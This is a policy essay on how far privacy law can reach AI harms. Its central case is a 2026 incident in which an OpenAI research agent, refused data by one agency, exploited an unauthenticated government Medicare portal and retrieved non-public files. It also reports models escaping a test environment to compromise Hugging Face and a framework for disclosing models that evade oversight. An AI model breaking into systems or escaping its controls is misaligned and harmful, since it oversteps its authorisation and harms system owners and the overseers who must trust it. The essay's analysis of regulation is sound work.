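Face recognition cases are easy to decide under privacy law because the companies need a database of faces, and most privacy laws treat biometric data that identify people as sensitive. In 2021 Australia's information commissioner found that Clearview AI had collected Australians' faces without consent, and ordered it to stop and to destroy the images. She did not have to decide how accurate or dangerous the software was. But a foreign company may still not obey such an order, and in August 2024 the country's privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, announced that her office would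 not pursue Clearview further.

Privacy powers work well against profiling because a guess about someone is still information about that person. If a supermarket's software infers from a customer's shopping that she is pregnant, the regulator can demand the legal basis for the inference and order the supermarket to delete it. These powers work less well if an insurer's model raises prices for everyone on her street, because the insurer may hold no profile of her at all.

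### Harms that depend only partly on data

In the Grok case, Canada's privacy commissioner reasoned that a fake image of a real person is personal information. That reasoning does not cover an abuse image of a child who does not exist, which is a matter for criminal law. Most privacy laws also exempt individuals acting for purely private purposes, so the regulator probably cannot act against a man who makes deepfakes of a colleague on his own computer and shows them to nobody.

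Privacy regulators usually protect children from AI by arguing that a child cannot agree to the use of her data. In February 2023, before its order against ChatGPT, Italy's Garante used this argument to stop the companion chatbot Replika from processing Italians' data. Replika had no working age check, and the Garante reasoned that a minor could not make the contract on which the service relied. It also worried about what the chatbot said to children and to emotionally fragile adults. But once Replika excludes children, the contract argument cannot protect a lonely 30-year-old whose chatbot encourages him to stop seeing his friends.

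Biased or wrong decisions are harder still for privacy powers to reach, because the data behind them may be correct. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which involved no AI, government software spread welfare recipients' yearly income evenly across the year, then demanded repayment from people whose earnings had gone up and down. The debt could be false even when the yearly income figure was accurate. A privacy regulator can object to the false debt as inaccurate information, but the central problem was that the government had no lawful basis for calculating debts that way. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that auditors later found the responsible agency had published only 13 of its 32 data-matching protocols.

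From 10 December 2026, Australian organisations must be open about using computer programs to make significant decisions about people, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. The duty also applies when a program is a key factor in a human's decision, so a bank could not avoid it by having an employee approve each result. Transparency should help a rejected applicant complain, but it won't show her whether the program rejects people like her more often. To find out, the bank may need data on its applicants' ethnicity or health, which is sensitive information that privacy law discourages it from collecting.

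AI agents raise the same difficulty in a more practical form. Suppose a man gives an agent access to his email and his bank account. Sending his payslip to the wrong person would be a data breach, but if the agent buys 40 non-refundable plane tickets, he loses far more, and it may have used his data exactly as he permitted. South Korea's PIPC may cover some of this in its handbook on agents, since limiting an agent's permissions helps prevent both mistakes.

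### Harms with no hook

A question about how to grow a dangerous bacterium contains no personal data, and neither does the answer. A cyberattack sometimes involves personal data, but the privacy regulator then usually starts with the organization that was attacked. If criminals use a chatbot to write code that steals a hospital's records, the hospital has to explain its security. The chatbot's developer never controlled the records, so it has no comparable duty to explain why its model wrote the code.

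Privacy duties can even complicate the developer's precautions. Someone seeking help with a weapon might spread his questions over ten conversations, and the developer can notice the pattern only if it keeps and links the conversations. A sensible privacy regulator would accept this as a legitimate interest, but the developer would still have to justify how long it keeps everyone else's conversations.

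Privacy law usually imposes no duty that applies when a model deceives its overseers. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a framework for disclosing what it calls misalignment, including cases in which models acted without authorisation, coordinated with other models or evaded oversight, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). All of these can happen without any personal data. California's AI safety law, SB 53, does require developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

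Unreleased models pose a different difficulty because they have no public users to complain and no app for a regulator to examine. A privacy regulator can ask a developer what data it used to train such a model, but will learn little from the answer about whether the model can break into a bank's computer systems.

### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website of Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament, describes it as an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare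 Statistics Reporting Service, a portal where researchers look up totals for health spending and drug subsidies.

The agent found that the portal's server would carry out instructions sent through the public interface without requiring an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file, which it then read back. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, compared this to climbing a fence that was not particularly high, and stressed that nobody had asked the agent to do it.

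OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email a day and a half later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. Albanese made it public on 24 September, and OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

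Australia's Privacy Act places its main duties on whoever holds personal information. *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, an article by the law firm Sparke Helmore that predates the Medicare news, explains how these duties apply when an AI agent breaks in. The holder must take reasonable steps to protect the information. If it suspects a serious breach, it must promptly assess whether one has happened, within 30 days. If the breach is likely to cause serious harm, the holder must tell the regulator and the people affected.

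Services Australia had these duties, but the portal held totals, which identify nobody. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, and the government also said no personal information was involved. If that is right, there was no breach to notify. OpenAI's delay probably did not miss any deadline in the Privacy Act either, because the duty to notify falls on the organisation whose data are exposed, not on the intruder.

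If the agent had reached patients' files, OpenAI could have had to answer for collecting health information by unlawful or unfair means. Patients could also have sued it under Australia's new right of action for serious invasions of privacy, although Sparke Helmore doubts that an individual could easily get evidence that the company was reckless. The agent would have behaved the same way in either case, so the privacy regulator's role depended on what data was on the server.

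Even so, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), where Kind is privacy commissioner, could usefully ask Services Australia whether the files the agent read contained names or passwords, and whether the server was connected to more sensitive systems. Services Australia holds information on about 27.5 million people, according to ANAO, the national audit office. The OAIC could also ask OpenAI whether it had kept or trained on what the agent retrieved.

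Those answers would have been useful, because the reassurance about patients' data came from the company responsible for the intrusion. According to ABC News, the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. Services Australia also has a poor record on privacy duties. IDM reports that it processed only 27% of its confirmed breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. The OAIC does not appear to have commented publicly on the Medicare breach.

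Without personal data, though, the regulator had no clear power to demand answers about the agent itself:

- Why did it respond to a refusal by breaking in somewhere else?
- Why could an agent without the usual safeguards reach live government websites?
- Why did OpenAI take almost two months to find the incident, and what else had its agents done?
- Has OpenAI corrected the behaviour, and who has checked?

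On the day Albanese spoke, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan, 2026) described further undisclosed attacks, including some on Australian government sites and one on the University of New Mexico. Outside researchers, not a regulator, had found them.

Criminal law did not fill the gap, because prosecutors under Australia's Criminal Code must show that a person intended the unauthorised access, which is difficult if an agent acted outside its instructions. On 10 November the government therefore announced plans for a dedicated AI safety regulator, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a "failure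 to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. Prosecutors could then focus on the company's precautions, without having to prove that anyone intended the agent to break in.

### Impact assessments and capability evaluations

A privacy impact assessment starts from the data a company plans to use, whereas capability evaluators test what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a dummy server.

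If OpenAI had done an impact assessment before the Medicare task, it would have described a request for spending totals, with little or no personal data, and would probably have rated the risk as low. An evaluator could instead have built a mock statistics portal, refused the agent the file it requested and watched what it did next. That test might well have revealed the problem, if the agent behaved the same way there as on the live internet.

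But evaluations can also do damage. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. According to Australia's cyber security agency, the models were trying to complete a benchmark of their maximum hacking ability (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames faulty test environments for recent failures of this kind and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. If he is right, part of the remedy is ordinary security work, which privacy regulators already understand. But they can require it only for systems that hold personal data.

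A bank or clinic can write an impact assessment for a chatbot it bought from someone else, but few could run a serious capability evaluation. A clinic worried about patients' files also needs the assessment more than the evaluation.

### Breach notices and AI incident reports

People receive a breach notice when somebody may have their data, so that they can change a password or watch their bank account. An AI incident report should describe how a model behaved, so that a regulator can warn others and look for the same behaviour elsewhere. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares the American and European rules on AI incidents, which appear below beside Australia's rule on data breaches.

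| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Privacy Act | Holder of the data | Data breach likely to cause serious harm | As soon as practicable |
| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, from early 2027 | Developer of a frontier model | Essentially the same as California's | 72 hours |
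| EU AI Act | Developer of one of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incident" | Without undue delay |

Australia's government has proposed a fixed 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches, according to Cyber Daily's *Australian organisations may soon face a 72-hour data breach reporting deadline* (2026). Organisations would still have 30 days to assess a suspected breach first.

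The Medicare incident did not clearly fall under any of these laws. Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported agent attacks exposed no personal data, which rules out a breach notice. They also conclude that no incident so far has clearly met the American definition of a critical incident. The European definition is in dispute. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A law written for AI can therefore miss an incident as easily as a privacy law can, if it defines its trigger by deaths or disasters.

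OpenAI has said that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Satter of Reuters. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, an inquiry by the prime minister's department, recommends that the government consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Such a requirement would have covered the Medicare agent. The threshold for reporting would be difficult to set. If a developer ran an agent two billion times and it overstepped its instructions in one of every million runs, the developer would have 2,000 incidents to report. A regulator would need a rule that distinguishes the break-in at a government server from cases where an agent merely opened the wrong folder.

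Companies would also have one more form to file. MinterEllison's *Continuing the conversation* lists several overlapping Australian laws that may already require an organisation to report the same breach, some within hours. A shared form would help if each regulator saw the answers it needed.

### Suspending data use and withholding a model

When a privacy regulator suspends data use, it can stop training, as Brazil's ANPD did with Meta, or take a service offline, as the Garante did with ChatGPT. These suspensions are based on how the company handles data, so the company can usually resume once it has changed its notices or legal basis, even if the model is the same.

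Developers decide whether to withhold a model based on what it can do. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 for nine months because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. Better privacy notices would not have addressed that fear. The delay was voluntary, though, and a developer under commercial pressure may decide differently. A privacy order is legally binding, so it doesn't depend on the developer's caution.

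Neither measure would have stopped the Medicare agent. There was no launch to delay because OpenAI had not released the agent, and no obvious use of personal data to suspend because it was looking for spending figures. A regulator would have needed power over how a developer runs its models internally, such as the power to bar agents in training from the open internet unless they are closely monitored. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company had introduced an "immediate intervention" system for agents capable of unauthorised actions, White reports. Until the planned regulator exists, Australia must rely largely on OpenAI's word that the system works.

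### The case for the privacy route

Kind has made the most direct case for using existing law. She said that AI companies' calls for more regulation raise the concern that they "don't know the extent to which they are regulated already". She described existing cybersecurity frameworks as central to frontier developers' work, and thought companies had largely ignored how those frameworks apply. The European Data Protection Board went further in July 2024 by urging EU countries to make their privacy authorities responsible for enforcing parts of the AI Act.

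Timing is a strong argument for using privacy powers. The OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator, can investigate a chatbot's use of personal data today, while the government plans to introduce its AI safety legislation in 2027. The regulator enforcing that legislation will then need staff, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has already asked where the people qualified to test models will come from.

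Privacy law also gives rights to individuals. Someone whose face is in a database can complain without waiting for a government to act. Complaints to the OAIC rose 60% between 2024–25 and 2025–26. The powers announced so far for Australia's AI regulator are over companies, so they may not help a person with a grievance about a chatbot. And because privacy law applies to every industry, it already covers small lenders and dating apps, which frontier safety laws will not cover.

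Australia's government used to rely on much the same reasoning. In April 2026, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) described established laws as the foundation for dealing with AI risks. Seven months later, the government was promising a new regulator. The old laws were still useful, but ministers had seen that they barely covered the Medicare breach.

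### The case against it

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in 2018 that data protection was becoming "the law of everything". She argued that under a broad definition of personal data, even weather data can qualify if a city uses them to influence how people behave on a street. In her view, a law that imposed demanding duties for all information would be impossible to follow or enforce. She proposed that the law stop depending on whether data are personal and instead provide remedies for harms that information causes.

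Regulators can reply that they already choose which cases to pursue, and that a narrow definition of personal data would let companies evade the law by removing names. This is a good answer to the worry about enforcement, but not to the objection that personal data is the wrong test. The Turkish authority's guidance covers a dentist's name in a chatbot's answer, while an AI agent's break-in to a government server may fall outside privacy law. A test based on harm would handle the break-in better, though courts would have to decide what counts as harm.

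Criticism of relying on consent is older. In 2013, the American law professor Daniel Solove argued in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that people deal with too many organisations to manage their data with each one, and cannot foresee what a company will learn by combining pieces of it. In October 2026, members of the Australian committee also questioned whether users who must opt out of AI training have really consented. The best reply is that regulators need not depend on consent. Turkey's KVKK treats it as a last resort for AI, and Canada's commissioner looked to safeguards in the Grok case.

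Companies object mainly to the cost. Anthropic's envoy, Jeffrey Bleich, told the same committee that Australia's rules make it difficult to develop AI models for the region. A company's complaint about its own regulation deserves some suspicion, but economists have found that privacy rules did harm elsewhere. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the GDPR drove about a third of apps out of Google's app store and halved the number of new ones entering it. App makers are mostly small, so the result may apply more to small AI developers than to those that can afford large legal teams. South Korea and Japan have responded to the objection by loosening their consent rules for AI training, which lowers the cost but also gives up some of the protection.

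The last objection is that privacy compliance gives people false reassurance. Ari Waldman, another American law professor, argued in *Privacy Law's False Promise* that companies produce policies, assessments and training courses that look like protection, and that regulators and courts too readily treat them as actual protection. The risk is greater with AI because users may take a regulator's approval of an app's data practices as a sign that the app is safe. DeepSeek's Korean users could easily have drawn that conclusion when the app returned to app stores.

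Safety paperwork can mislead in the same way, so this problem does not favor one kind of regulator over another. But it does give privacy regulators a reason to say in each decision what they did not examine. The PIPC could easily have added a sentence to its announcement explaining that it had not tested the chatbot's answers.
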